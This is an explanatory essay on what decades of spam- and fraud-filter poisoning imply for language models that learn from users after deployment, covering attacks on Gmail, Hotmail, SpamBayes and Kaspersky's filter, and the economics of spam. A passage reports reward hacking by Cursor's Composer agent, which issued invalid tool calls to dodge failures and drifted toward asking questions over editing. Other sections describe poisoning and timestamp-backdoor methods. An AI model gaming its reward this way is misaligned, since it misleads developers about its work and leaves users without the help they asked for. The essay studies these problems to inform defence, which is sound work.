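# What abuse-filter arms races imply for language models that learn after deployment

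## How spam filters and language models learn from their users

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into messages people want and messages they don't. Email providers have run such filters for decades, and payment companies and social networks run similar programs that look for fraudulent transactions and fake accounts. Engineers train most of these programs on examples that someone has marked as abusive or legitimate, and the training procedure finds a rule that separates the two. Many of the examples come from users, some of whom are spammers.

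Until recently, language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, did nearly all their learning before release. A few developers now also train them after release on what users do with them. Spam filters are an obvious precedent, but people disagree about what their history shows. Some think it shows that a learning system can work despite a fair amount of corrupted feedback. Others think filters get too much credit, because pressure on spammers' payment processors and web hosts did more to curb abuse. Still others think a general-purpose model differs too much from a filter for the history to apply.

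### Filters, labels and retraining

In machine-learning terms a filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category. A simple email filter turns a message into a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ (how often a certain phrase occurs, how new the sending domain is), multiplies each by a weight that reflects how strongly it points to spam, and adds up the results. Messages with a total above some threshold go to the spam folder. If there were only two such numbers, one could plot every message as a point on a sheet of paper, and the threshold would be a line across it:

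$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 = c.$$

This line is the decision boundary. Real filters use far more features and more complicated rules, so nobody can draw their boundary, but it still exists, and retraining moves it.

*The War Against Spam*, written around 2007 by three Google engineers, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes how Gmail's spam filter learned from its users. Users could click "Report Spam" on a message that had reached the inbox, or "Not Spam" on one that the filter had wrongly caught. Gmail used the clicks to keep a running reputation for each source of mail, such as a domain or an internet address. Mail from a source with a very low reputation went straight to spam, and a reputation could change very quickly. The clicks also became training labels, which mark the category each example belongs to, and Gmail's software inferred new classification rules from the labelled messages. The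 new rules made their own mistakes, users reported some of them, and the cycle repeated.

The labels were patchy because users label a message only when the filter has made a mistake, and many never do. If a new kind of spam gets past the filter and fewer than half of its recipients report it, a system that treats all unreported mail as legitimate will mislabel most copies in the next filter's training set. Legitimate mail wrongly sent to the spam folder is even harder to correct, since hardly anyone looks there. Taylor and colleagues used rules of thumb to choose which messages to train on, and methods that can learn from a few labelled messages among many unlabelled ones.

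They also needed speed. The source and wording of a phishing campaign could change hourly, so the filter had to adapt after relatively few examples. But a filter that moves its boundary after a few reports will do so even when those reports are dishonest.

Attacks on a learned filter include evasion and poisoning. Evasion means crafting an input so that an already trained model misjudges it. When email providers began checking that a message really came from the domain it named, spammers opened thousands of accounts at reputable free email services and sent their mail from there. The messages passed the check without changing the filter. Poisoning means supplying training data or feedback to change what a model learns. Suppose a spammer also sends his mail to a thousand accounts of his own and clicks "Not Spam" on every message. The clicks become labels, his reputation rises, and the next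 filter delivers his mail to everybody. Taylor and colleagues report plenty of evasion but no case of poisoning, though Google later described poisoning campaigns against Gmail.

### How a rating becomes a change in a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. Given the words so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's weights determine those probabilities, as the multipliers do in the simple filter, but there are billions of weights and nobody can say what most of them individually mean. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer runs the model through an enormous amount of text, and at each token an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable.

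A model fresh from pretraining can continue text plausibly, but that is not enough to answer questions well. Developers therefore use preference tuning, which makes well-rated answers more likely and badly rated ones less likely. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, a rater picks one of two answers. The method treats this choice as a classification problem, as the conference organiser AI Engineer (2026) explains, and adjusts the weights so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other. In its original form, it needs no new answers from the model during training. Reinforcement learning scores the answers a model produces and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score, called the reward, can come from an automatic test, a second model that imitates human raters, or users' behaviour.

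Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published an unusually clear account of rewards that come from users. Its Tab feature is a model that guesses a programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained the arithmetic with a simplified reward. Suppose the company wants the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance, $p$, is at least 25%. It can award 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

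$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds 25%. Below that point, silence pays better.

To get from rewards to weights, Cursor uses a policy gradient method. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ (showing a particular suggestion, say) when the user's code is in state $s$, and $R(s,a)$ for the reward that follows. The direction in which to move the weights so as to raise the average reward $J$ is

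$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right].$$

For each suggestion, training computes the change in the weights that would have made it more likely and scales that change by the reward, so a negative reward reverses it. It then averages these changes over a great many suggestions. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so one person's keypress contributes very little, but it affects the same weights that produce everyone else's suggestions.

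The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the model that is now in training, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. In 2025 a round took 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Jackson and colleagues wrote that the approach was unusual, since most other providers trained on fixed datasets or used paid labellers and released a new model every few months.

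### From stored notes to continuous updates

In January 2026, the big general chatbots still did not learn from their users by changing their weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained that a leading model's weights stay frozen after deployment, so telling it that it did a good job doesn't change them. Anthropic's chatbot Claude can seem to remember a user, but only because it stores notes from past chats in a separate database and consults them when needed. These notes are text that somebody can read, correct or delete, and each normally affects one user or organisation. A change to the weights, by contrast, is spread across numbers that nobody can read, and it affects everyone who uses that version of the model.

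On some tasks notes are also a poor substitute for learning. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, complicated rules to follow while a second model, posing as a user, tried to get it to break them and adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. Without learning, Qwen3-8B kept to its rules 27.2% of the time. With examples from earlier conversations to read, it did so 24.1% of the time. Training on the stream of conversations raised the figure to between 43.9% and 75.2%, depending on the algorithm, and the best algorithm also roughly halved the loss of performance on earlier scenarios. The study tested one model on 100 scenarios, with an automatic checker in place of human feedback, so it is weak evidence of how learning from real users would go, but it does show why weight updates are appealing. The system trained an adapter, a small add-on set of weights, and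 left the original weights frozen. Developers like adapters because they are inexpensive, though AI Engineer cautions that training fewer numbers does not by itself protect a model's existing abilities.

With periodic updates, which fall between frozen weights and continuous learning, a developer collects feedback for weeks or months and puts it into a new release. Users' influence on that release varies. For GitHub's rival to Cursor's Tab, user behaviour helped to choose which model was released but did not set the reward used to train it. GitHub trained the model on recordings of staff volunteers editing code, then refined it with rewards from a large AI grader. It then showed the best candidates to a small share of ordinary users and compared how often they accepted or hid suggestions. GitHub tried nearly thirty candidates over the summer of 2025 and rejected them all before one passed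 in November, with an acceptance rate 26.5% above that of the version it replaced.

Applied Compute and the startup Cognition together trained a model for the Windsurf code editor. Applied Compute kept customers' code out of training and based the model's penalty for slowness on how soon in-house testers gave up waiting. Cognition went further with a later model of its own, giving a small group of users early access so that it could tune the model on their feedback, according to *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*. *Adaptive Data Flywheel (2026)* describes a company assistant whose builders used feedback from its users to fine-tune a model for routing questions. The new model was about a tenth the size of the old one and reached 96% accuracy. OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the model had become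 sycophantic.

At least one leading general model has also been trained on records of use. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 after acquiring Cursor. Cursor stated that the training data included trillions of tokens capturing developers' real interactions with coding agents. It is less clear whether Grok also learns continuously. Musk had promised weekly improvements to an earlier version in February 2026, and Basenor's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live*, a post on an online shop's blog, inferred that usage was changing the model. That inference is weak evidence, because a company can produce weekly releases in other ways.

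Companies that sell learning from use as a product make firmer statements. Ronak Malde, who runs the startup Trajectory, said in mid-2026 that it was working with five AI companies, including Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Decagon, which automates customer service. Some of that work was already in production, according to Pulse 2.0's *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning*. Trajectory's software records users' corrections, edits and repeated prompts. According to AI Engineer's *Trajectory*, the client decides which data enters training, and every update has to pass the client's own tests and approval process before release.

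The Gradient Flow newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counted more than twenty startups built around versions of this loop by about September 2026. These include systems that only store memories or rewrite their own instructions, which are cheap to run and easy to reverse. Gradient Flow considers routine weight updates harder and expects them to take hold first where volume is high and feedback is clear. Programming fits both conditions well, since code either runs or fails and a developer either keeps a change or rewrites it.

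### Cursor's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's coding agent. When a programmer asks for a change, it reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. Developers usually train such agents on simulated programming tasks. They can simulate a computer very faithfully, but a programmer is much harder to simulate. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that Cursor had therefore begun to train Composer on live sessions with its customers.

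Each round starts with a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, in public use. Software in the editor records how users respond to the model's work, and Cursor's servers convert billions of tokens of interaction into reward signals. A training run then uses these signals to update all the model's weights. Cursor tests the new checkpoint for unexpected regressions, using its own benchmark, CursorBench, among other tests. If it finds no significant regression, it releases the checkpoint and begins collecting data for the next round.

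The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. As with Tab, speed matters because feedback on an old version is a poor guide to improving the current one, and training on it raises the risk of pushing some behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh feedback is noisy, so training needs large batches to make progress.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving some users the newly trained version and comparing them with the rest. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delay fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. If they are accurate, the gains are modest, but the process can be repeated the same afternoon.

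Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking, in which training finds behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. The first involved tool calls, the commands by which Composer reads a file or runs a program. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, it learned to issue invalid calls and so avoid a negative reward. The policy gradient suggests how this could happen. Most real attempts at a hard task failed, and each failure made further real attempts less likely. Nothing lowered the probability of invalid calls, so it rose as the probability of real attempts fell. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

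In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could not be penalised for code it never wrote. Training therefore favoured asking the user a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Some of those questions were welcome because the request was ambiguous, but nothing in the reward counteracted this by encouraging edits. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

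Both faults resemble Gmail's trouble with users who never click. The designers of each system had to decide how to treat cases with no verdict, and the learning process exploited or amplified whatever they chose. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a built-in corrective, because people with work to do reject faults that a benchmark might miss, and every hack amounts to a bug report. That is plausible for faults that annoy users, but less reassuring for the clarifying questions. Each question could seem polite, and the problem came to light only because someone was watching the overall editing rate.

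In both episodes, Composer's users were programmers trying to get their work done, not attackers. The distortions came from gaps in how Cursor turned their behaviour into rewards.

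## The case that learning systems can live with poisoned feedback

Unlike Composer's users, some users of an email service try to mislead it, and the engineers who run spam filters plan for them. Bursztein led anti-abuse research at Google when he wrote the overview *Attacks against machine learning* (2018). He tells engineers to assume that attackers will turn any feedback mechanism against legitimate users and content, but he still recommends learned filters.

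The argument behind that advice is roughly that attackers have fed false feedback to filters for years, and the filters have kept working. This works because engineers routinely cap how much any one user can contribute, compare each new version with the old one, and require every version to pass a fixed test set. On this view, poisoned feedback is an ongoing problem to manage, like shoplifting, and a poor reason to stop learning. A filter that stopped learning would also fall behind, because attackers keep changing what they send. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

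### How poison gets into a word-counting filter

To see what the engineering has to prevent, it helps to look at a filter without much of it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. SpamBayes gives every word $w$ a spam score:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}.$$

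Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain the word. A score near 0 marks a word as innocent and a score near 1 marks it as spammy. Because a word seen only once or twice could get an extreme score by chance, SpamBayes pulls each score towards a neutral starting value $x$:

$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N(w)\,P_S(w)}{s+N(w)},$$

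where $N(w)$ is the number of training emails containing the word and $s$ sets how strong the pull is. To judge a new email, the filter combines the scores of up to 150 of its most telling words into one number between 0 and 1. By default, anything up to 0.15 counts as legitimate, anything above 0.9 as spam, and the rest as "unsure".

Suppose a building firm trains the filter on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails. The word "scaffolding" appears in 20 of the legitimate emails and 2 of the spam, so its raw score is 2/22, or about 0.09. An attacker now sends the firm 100 advertisements that also contain the word. The firm labels them as spam, which they are, and retrains. There are now 5,100 spam emails, of which 102 mention scaffolding:

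$$P_S = \frac{102/5100}{102/5100 + 20/5000} = \frac{0.02}{0.024} \approx 0.83.$$

The pull towards neutral makes little difference. With $s=1$ and $x=0.5$, the adjusted score goes from 0.11 to 0.83. The scores of common words are much harder to change. A word found in 1,000 legitimate emails and 100 spam emails also starts at 0.09, but the same 100 advertisements raise it only to 0.16. The advertisements therefore mostly damage the scores of rarer words, such as the names of products, firms and people.

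All the labels in this example are correct, and a check for dishonest reporters would have found none. The attacker only had to know that the firm would train on whatever he sent. He never clicked a button or broke into an account.

Nelson and colleagues describe a "dictionary attack," in which every attack email contains a huge list of words. The attacker wants the filter to throw out so much legitimate mail that people switch it off, which lets the advertisements through. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, which included slang and misspellings missing from the dictionary. With a training set of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, about 100 Usenet-version attack emails, a 1% share, were enough to make SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

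That 1% is a little misleading, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, because the attack emails were enormous. At 2%, they contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as the whole original training set, so an administrator might well notice them.

A focused attack tries to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending emails that contain only words likely to appear in it. Nelson and colleagues added 300 such emails to a 5,000-message inbox. When the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target email, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets, though they tried only 20, so the percentage is rough. A defence that measured each email's effect on training caught every dictionary email but could not distinguish the focused ones from ordinary spam.

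*Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a later book chapter on these attacks, lists several programs that use the same learning algorithm, including the spam filter in Mozilla's Thunderbird and the learning component of SpamAssassin. It adds that the damage would depend on how much each program relies on the learned score. SpamBayes relied on it completely. An engineer who shares Bursztein's views could reasonably reply that nobody should run a large email service on a learned score alone.

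### Attacks on filters in service

Large services have faced the cruder kind of poisoning, in which the labels are false. Scarrow (2010), in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, announced that Microsoft had sued a Connecticut man, Boris Mizhen, and others over what it believed was one of the largest spam attacks ever on its Hotmail service. Microsoft alleged that they had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate. According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*, Microsoft alleged in its complaint that they moved up to 200,000 messages a day out of junk folders. An associate of Mizhen's then cited the resulting statistics to Microsoft as proof that people wanted the mail, and Microsoft believed him and unblocked it.

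These are a plaintiff's allegations, but a company has little reason to make up being fooled. The false clicks worked for at least a while, partly because they persuaded a person.

By September 2010, the trick of mass-clicking "not spam" was familiar enough for a client to propose it to Word to the Wise, an email-delivery consultancy. The company's *Beware the TINS Army* (2010) warned senders against it because Yahoo, Hotmail and AOL all watched for it, and Yahoo was likely to block the offender's mail permanently.

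Spammers also voted in a less conspicuous way. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using bots to click "not spam" from hijacked accounts. These false votes let spammers' machines keep sending for longer. A new method, which grouped accounts by their behaviour, flagged 1.1 million as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. The provider stayed in business despite the false votes, which gives some support to the reassuring view, but existing detection methods could not catch this very large attack.

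Gmail is the best-known case of poisoned feedback. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam", and counts at least four large attempts to skew the classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not say how far any attempt moved the decision boundary.

Bursztein also describes attacks in the opposite direction, in which false complaints lead a system to treat good content as abusive. He calls this feedback weaponization. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores. Somebody on a black-market forum explained how to use Google to eliminate a competitor. Some attackers bought fake engagement for innocent people's content, either to hide their own content among it or to get those people punished. Bursztein therefore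 advises against letting feedback trigger penalties directly. The CNN campaign targeted a public rating, though, and he does not claim that it retrained a filter.

The best source on a measured attack against a production filter is *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky. It describes Kaspersky's attack on its own DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds suspicious emails until the main spam filter has had time to update its rules. DeepQuarantine looks only at technical headers, such as the name of the sender's mail program, and trains on the main filter's verdicts. This makes it open to a focused attack that uses headers instead of words. To delay a rival company's mail, an attacker can send blatant spam with headers that imitate the rival's. The main filter correctly labels it as spam, and DeepQuarantine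 learns to distrust those headers.

Kaspersky's engineers found that simple imitation required poisoning about 5% of the training set. With 100 million training emails, the attacker would have to send more than 5 million, and the company's monitoring would probably detect them. The engineers then tried a backdoor, a timestamp in the poisoned headers that matched the model's release date, so that the model would start flagging the rival's mail on that day. This required poisoning only 0.1% of the training set, or 100,000 emails.

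Neither attack showed up in precision (the fraction of spam verdicts that are right) or recall (the fraction of spam that the model catches), probably because the engineers had poisoned the test data in the same proportion as the training data. This was realistic, since both came from the same stream of mail, but it meant that a poisoned model scored well for giving the verdicts the attacker had trained it to give. A statistical test built to compare the old and new models detected most of the attacks. When the engineers set the timestamp a year ahead, neither that test nor any other test before release detected the attack.

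The attackers in this exercise were insiders who knew which headers mattered and where the labels came from, so an outsider would find it harder. The exercise still weakens the claim that routine engineering is enough, because a patient attacker could have passed the routine checks.

### What the accuracy figures can show

By Google's account, none of this has visibly harmed Gmail. In August 2026, Google's *Gmail* safety page stated that the service blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and put the number of spam emails at nearly 10 million a minute. In late 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* gave the same percentage and stated that Gmail's more than 2.5 billion users had reported 35% fewer scams than in the same weeks a year earlier. Part of the improvement came from a language model trained on spam and phishing. According to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest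 AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024), the model helped block 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times as many user reports each day.

The 99.9% figure has hardly changed in a decade. TechRadar repeated it in 2019, and it was already in the headline of Van Allen (2015), *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*. But that headline was based on the share of spam in an average Gmail inbox, which was less than 0.1%, and not on the share of spam blocked. An inbox with 1,000 wanted emails and one piece of spam meets that description whether the filter stopped a hundred other messages or a hundred thousand. The later numbers are also hard to reconcile. A filter that already stops 99.9% of spam cannot stop 20% more of the same spam, so either the spam had changed or the two figures measure different things.

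A more basic problem is that no provider can count the spam that its filter classified as legitimate and nobody reported, which is what a successful poisoning campaign would produce. Lost legitimate mail is also hard to count. Taylor and colleagues interpret users' neglect of their spam folders as a sign that the filter is precise, but users who neglect those folders also miss the filter's mistakes.

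The figures rule out a collapse. If Gmail's filter had failed badly for a few weeks in the winter of 2017–18, a billion people would have seen it. But smaller failures could have occurred without showing up in the figures, such as a small sender's mail vanishing for a month or one spammer's reputation staying high for longer than it should have.

### Why the price of a label matters

Fraud filters learn from labels that are slower to arrive and harder to fake. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system modelled on one in daily use at a payments company. Fixed rules block the most obvious frauds, and a classifier scores the payments that get through. Investigators phone the cardholders behind the riskiest payments and record each payment as genuine or fraudulent. Customers report other frauds by disputing a charge, which can lead to a chargeback,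 the reversal of the payment. Any payment that nobody has disputed after a set time, perhaps a month, counts as genuine. The company retrains the classifier at the end of each day on whatever labels have come in.

A fraudster who wants to teach this system that his kind of payment is genuine has to make the payment with a real card, get it past the rules and the classifier, and hope that the cardholder doesn't notice for a month. If he fails, the company blocks the card, and his example enters the training set with the correct label. False accusations of fraud also take effort, since a customer has to go through an administrative procedure to dispute a payment. Merchants have a quicker route at Stripe, a payments company whose model also learns from the payments they mark as fraudulent, according to its *Transaction risk prevention* guide. Such labels could have some influence on the model,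 because only about one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, according to Stripe's *How we built it*.

Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, one of whom worked at the payments company Worldline, consider poisoning such a system extremely hard, even for many fraudsters acting together (*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, 2023). They reason that a payments company processes so many transactions a day that the fraudsters could not inject enough to matter.

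Volume can't be the whole explanation, because webmail providers have it too and attackers poisoned their feedback anyway. An attacker seldom needs to outweigh all the labels in a training set. He needs to outweigh those that bear on his own case. If $n$ honest labels concern his mail and he wants a share $q$ of the total, he must forge $qn/(1-q)$ labels. At a price of $c$ each, the attack costs

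$$C = \frac{q}{1-q}\,n\,c.$$

Suppose 2,000 honest users have voted on a spammer's mail and he wants half of all the votes. He needs 2,000 votes of his own, which would cost $2 at a tenth of a cent per click from a hijacked account, or $200,000 at $100 per label. The billions of votes on other senders' mail don't change this cost. Users rarely check their spam folders, which also keeps $n$, the number of honest votes, small for "Not Spam" clicks. A provider has little control over $n$, but it can often choose to rely on signals with a higher $c$, the cost per label.

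Hotel reviews come close to a natural experiment on $c$. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. A fake review on Expedia therefore required paying for a hotel night and left a credit card record. The researchers tested whether hotels with more reason to cheat had better ratings on TripAdvisor than on Expedia, compared with other hotels, and whether those hotels' neighbours had worse ones. They did not try to identify individual fakes.

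By the study's estimate, an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner, when the average hotel had 120 reviews in all. A hotel next door to such an independent had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The estimates assume that the two sites' users have no honest reason to judge small independents differently, which nobody can fully verify. Still, it is hard to think of an innocent reason why bad reviews of the neighbours would cluster on the site where reviewing was free.

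Having to buy a product before reviewing it doesn't stop every fake reviewer. A ten-month study published by the American Association for Physician Leadership found sellers recruiting buyers in private Facebook groups. The buyers purchased a product and left a five-star review, and the sellers refunded the price, taxes and fees, sometimes adding a commission of $5 to $10. Since the seller also receives the purchase price, the review costs the seller much less than the product's listed price.

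Providers can also make feedback harder to poison without charging money. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor proposed in 2008 that a filter should weight spam reports by each reporter's record, so that a new user's reports count for little until that user has built up a history of honest reporting. Hijacked accounts weaken this defence because the attacker inherits the owner's record.

The argument from cost has the most trouble with an attack that earns the attacker money as it poisons the filter. Paladini, Monti and colleagues, in *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), simulated one on bank-transfer filters, using real customers' transactions and artificial frauds. The attacker studies a victim's habits, builds an imitation of the bank's filter, and submits only transfers that the imitation passes. When the bank's filter accepts one, the attacker gets the stolen money and the transfer enters the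 training set as legitimate. This shifts the filter's boundary a little in his favour, so he can try a larger sum next time.

When the attacker had partial or no knowledge of the bank's system, the bank detected the attack 55% to 91% of the time. But it often detected the attack late, after as long as a couple of months, and the average amount stolen ranged from €41,995 to €388,342, depending on the setting. The bank's huge volume of other transactions gave little protection, since the attacker was manipulating what the filter had learned about only thirty customers.

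Attackers face practical obstacles that a simulation leaves out. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) points out that earlier attacks on card-fraud filters assume a banking Trojan, a malicious program on the victim's device that lets the attacker see past transactions. Planting one is much harder than stealing a card number, so fewer criminals could try.

Much of the feedback that language models receive is at the low-effort end of this scale. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer takes about as much effort as a "Not Spam" click, so a fraud filter's good record is weak evidence that a model could safely learn from such feedback.

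### Who or what kept the filters working

Even if the filters held, it is hard to tell which defence stopped the attacks. Bursztein lists a reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep-learning classifier among Gmail's defences, along with "a few other secret techniques". An attack that fails against this combination might have failed against any one part of it. To find out, Google would have to switch parts off during an attack, which it has good reason not to do.

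Operators keep this information secret to avoid helping attackers. Taylor and colleagues explained that sorting Gmail's spam folder by score could have helped users find misfiled mail, but would also have been very useful to spammers testing their own messages. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues could not disclose any of their partner's real blocking rules. Kaspersky's engineers concluded from their own experiments that companies should take extreme care over what they reveal about training. Secrecy probably does make poisoning harder, but it also means that outsiders learn about attacks mainly when an operator chooses to describe them, and operators have more reason to describe the ones they stopped.

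Filters may also have survived partly because evasion was usually easier than poisoning, so few people seriously tried to poison them. Lunghi and colleagues concentrate on evasion because they consider it the more pressing danger for fraud filters, as a criminal who can disguise a payment has no need to retrain the filter. If this explains the filters' survival, their record is less reassuring for a system that is easier to poison than to evade.

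Spammers faced legal action as well as engineering defenses. Hotmail's filter had learned from false votes and Microsoft's staff had accepted them as evidence, so the company sued. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) reports that Microsoft had already sued Mizhen in 2003, and that he settled by agreeing to pay $2 million and stop spamming Hotmail's users.

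## The case that payment and hosting controls did more than filters

Microsoft's lawsuits against Mizhen attacked the business behind spam, which some researchers think was always its most vulnerable part. In their view, filters made spamming more expensive, but spammers could make up the loss by sending more messages. They could not so easily replace a bank that accepted card payments for them. Most of the evidence comes from four studies published between 2008 and 2012 by an overlapping group of researchers, many at the University of California, San Diego. The researchers infiltrated a spam network, bought goods from the shops it advertised, and analysed the sellers' leaked accounts.

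### One sale, from inbox to bank

On 27 October 2010, the Grum botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely) sent an email titled "VIAGRA Official Site". Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced the purchase that followed in *Click Trajectories* (2011). The email linked to a domain bought nine days earlier from a Russian registrar, a company that sells domain names. A server in China directed the buyer's browser to a machine in Brazil, which displayed a shop called Pharmacy Express.

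The shop belonged to Mailien, a Russian affiliate programme. Affiliate programmes supply the shop, the goods and the payment processing, and pay independent advertisers, such as spammers, a commission on each sale. A checkout page hosted in Turkey took the buyer's card details. The buyer's bank then paid Azerigazbank in Azerbaijan, which provided the merchant account, which a business needs to accept cards. Ten days later an envelope arrived from a supplier in Chennai, India.

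A defender could try to stop this sale by filtering the email, shutting down the botnet, removing the domain or the web server, or closing the merchant account. Levchenko and colleagues compare such measures by how much a replacement would cost the sellers and how much revenue they would lose while looking for one.

### What a million messages earned

*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) studied how often spam leads to a sale. The researchers infiltrated a botnet called Storm, whose infected computers received their orders through other infected computers that acted as relays. They ran eight relays of their own and changed the orders passing through them so that links in the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised sites. They counted a sale whenever a visitor to the copied pharmacy site reached the purchase page, though the site took no payment details.

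Over 26 days, Storm tried to send about 348 million pharmacy emails through these relays. Mail servers accepted roughly 24% of them. The site received 10,522 visits and made 28 "sales", worth $2,731.88.

Suppose a spammer sends $N$ messages at a cost of $c$ each. If $r$ is the number of sales per message, $v$ the average value of a sale and $k$ the spammer's commission, his profit is

$$\Pi = N(rkv - c).$$

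With a commission of 40%, which was typical for successful advertisers, Storm's campaign would have earned the spammer, in dollars per million messages,

$$\frac{0.40 \times 2731.88}{347.6} \approx 3.14.$$

Hiring someone to send a million messages reportedly cost a little under $80, so a spammer who paid that price would have lost about $77 per million. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's operators were sending the pharmacy spam for their own profit, at little cost beyond a few programmers' wages. The researchers' relays handled about 1.5% of the botnet. If the rest generated sales at the same rate, the campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million a year.

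Twenty-eight sales is a tiny sample, and Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rate to other campaigns. Later evidence suggests that some spammers did much better. *PharmaLeaks* (McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2012) studied records that leaked from three affiliate programmes, GlavMed, SpamIt and RX-Promotion, during a feud between their owners. The records covered more than $185 million in sales. The researchers had placed orders with all three programmes and found every one in the records, which is good evidence that the records were genuine. One advertiser had earned close to $3 million using several botnets, which he probably rented. Either he paid much less than $80 per million messages or his messages sold much more than Storm's.

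The programmes' owners kept a fairly small share of revenue as profit. Of every $100 that RX-Promotion took between March and September 2010, about $38 went on commissions, $18 on drugs and shipping, $13 on payment processing and $15 on other costs, leaving $16 in profit. After it lost payment processing for controlled drugs, RX-Promotion made a loss in at least one month.

The profit formula helps explain why these researchers consider payments so important. A filter lowers $r$, and a spammer can respond by raising $N$. According to Kanich and colleagues, this is roughly what happened. Blacklists of spamming machines drove spammers to build large botnets, and content filters led them to vary their wording and send even more messages. But if the shop cannot take payments, $v$ is zero, and sending more messages doesn't help.

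### Why the hosting takedowns wore off

Storm and Grum depended on control servers, which had to be housed somewhere. In 2008, botnets controlled from servers at McColo, a hosting company in California, were sending more than 75% of all spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). On 11 November 2008, the companies that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. Global spam fell by as much as 60%, according to Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009).

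The effect was large but temporary. Spam began to rise again after two weeks, and by the second half of March 2009 Google was seeing as much as before. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, had expected the gangs to infect many more computers, this time with software that did not try to contact McColo. It also pointed out that it and others had warned about McColo for several years before anyone disconnected it.

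Even while the effect lasted, people with good filters may have noticed little change. Clayton, in *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009), examined mail arriving at a medium-sized British internet provider. Spam fell sharply there too, but some improvised methods of detecting it became less effective after the shutdown, which suggests that McColo's botnets had been sending a disproportionate amount of easily blocked spam.

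In March 2011, Microsoft obtained a court order and, with US marshals, seized the control servers of Rustock, another large botnet. The *PharmaLeaks* records show that Rustock's operators had received over $1.9 million in commissions, which at a 40% rate corresponds to about $5 million in sales. SpamIt alone took $92 million between 2007 and 2010. The comparison probably understates Rustock's importance to the pill sellers, because botnet operators also worked for other programmes and rented out their machines. But an affiliate programme that lost one botnet still had hundreds of other advertisers.

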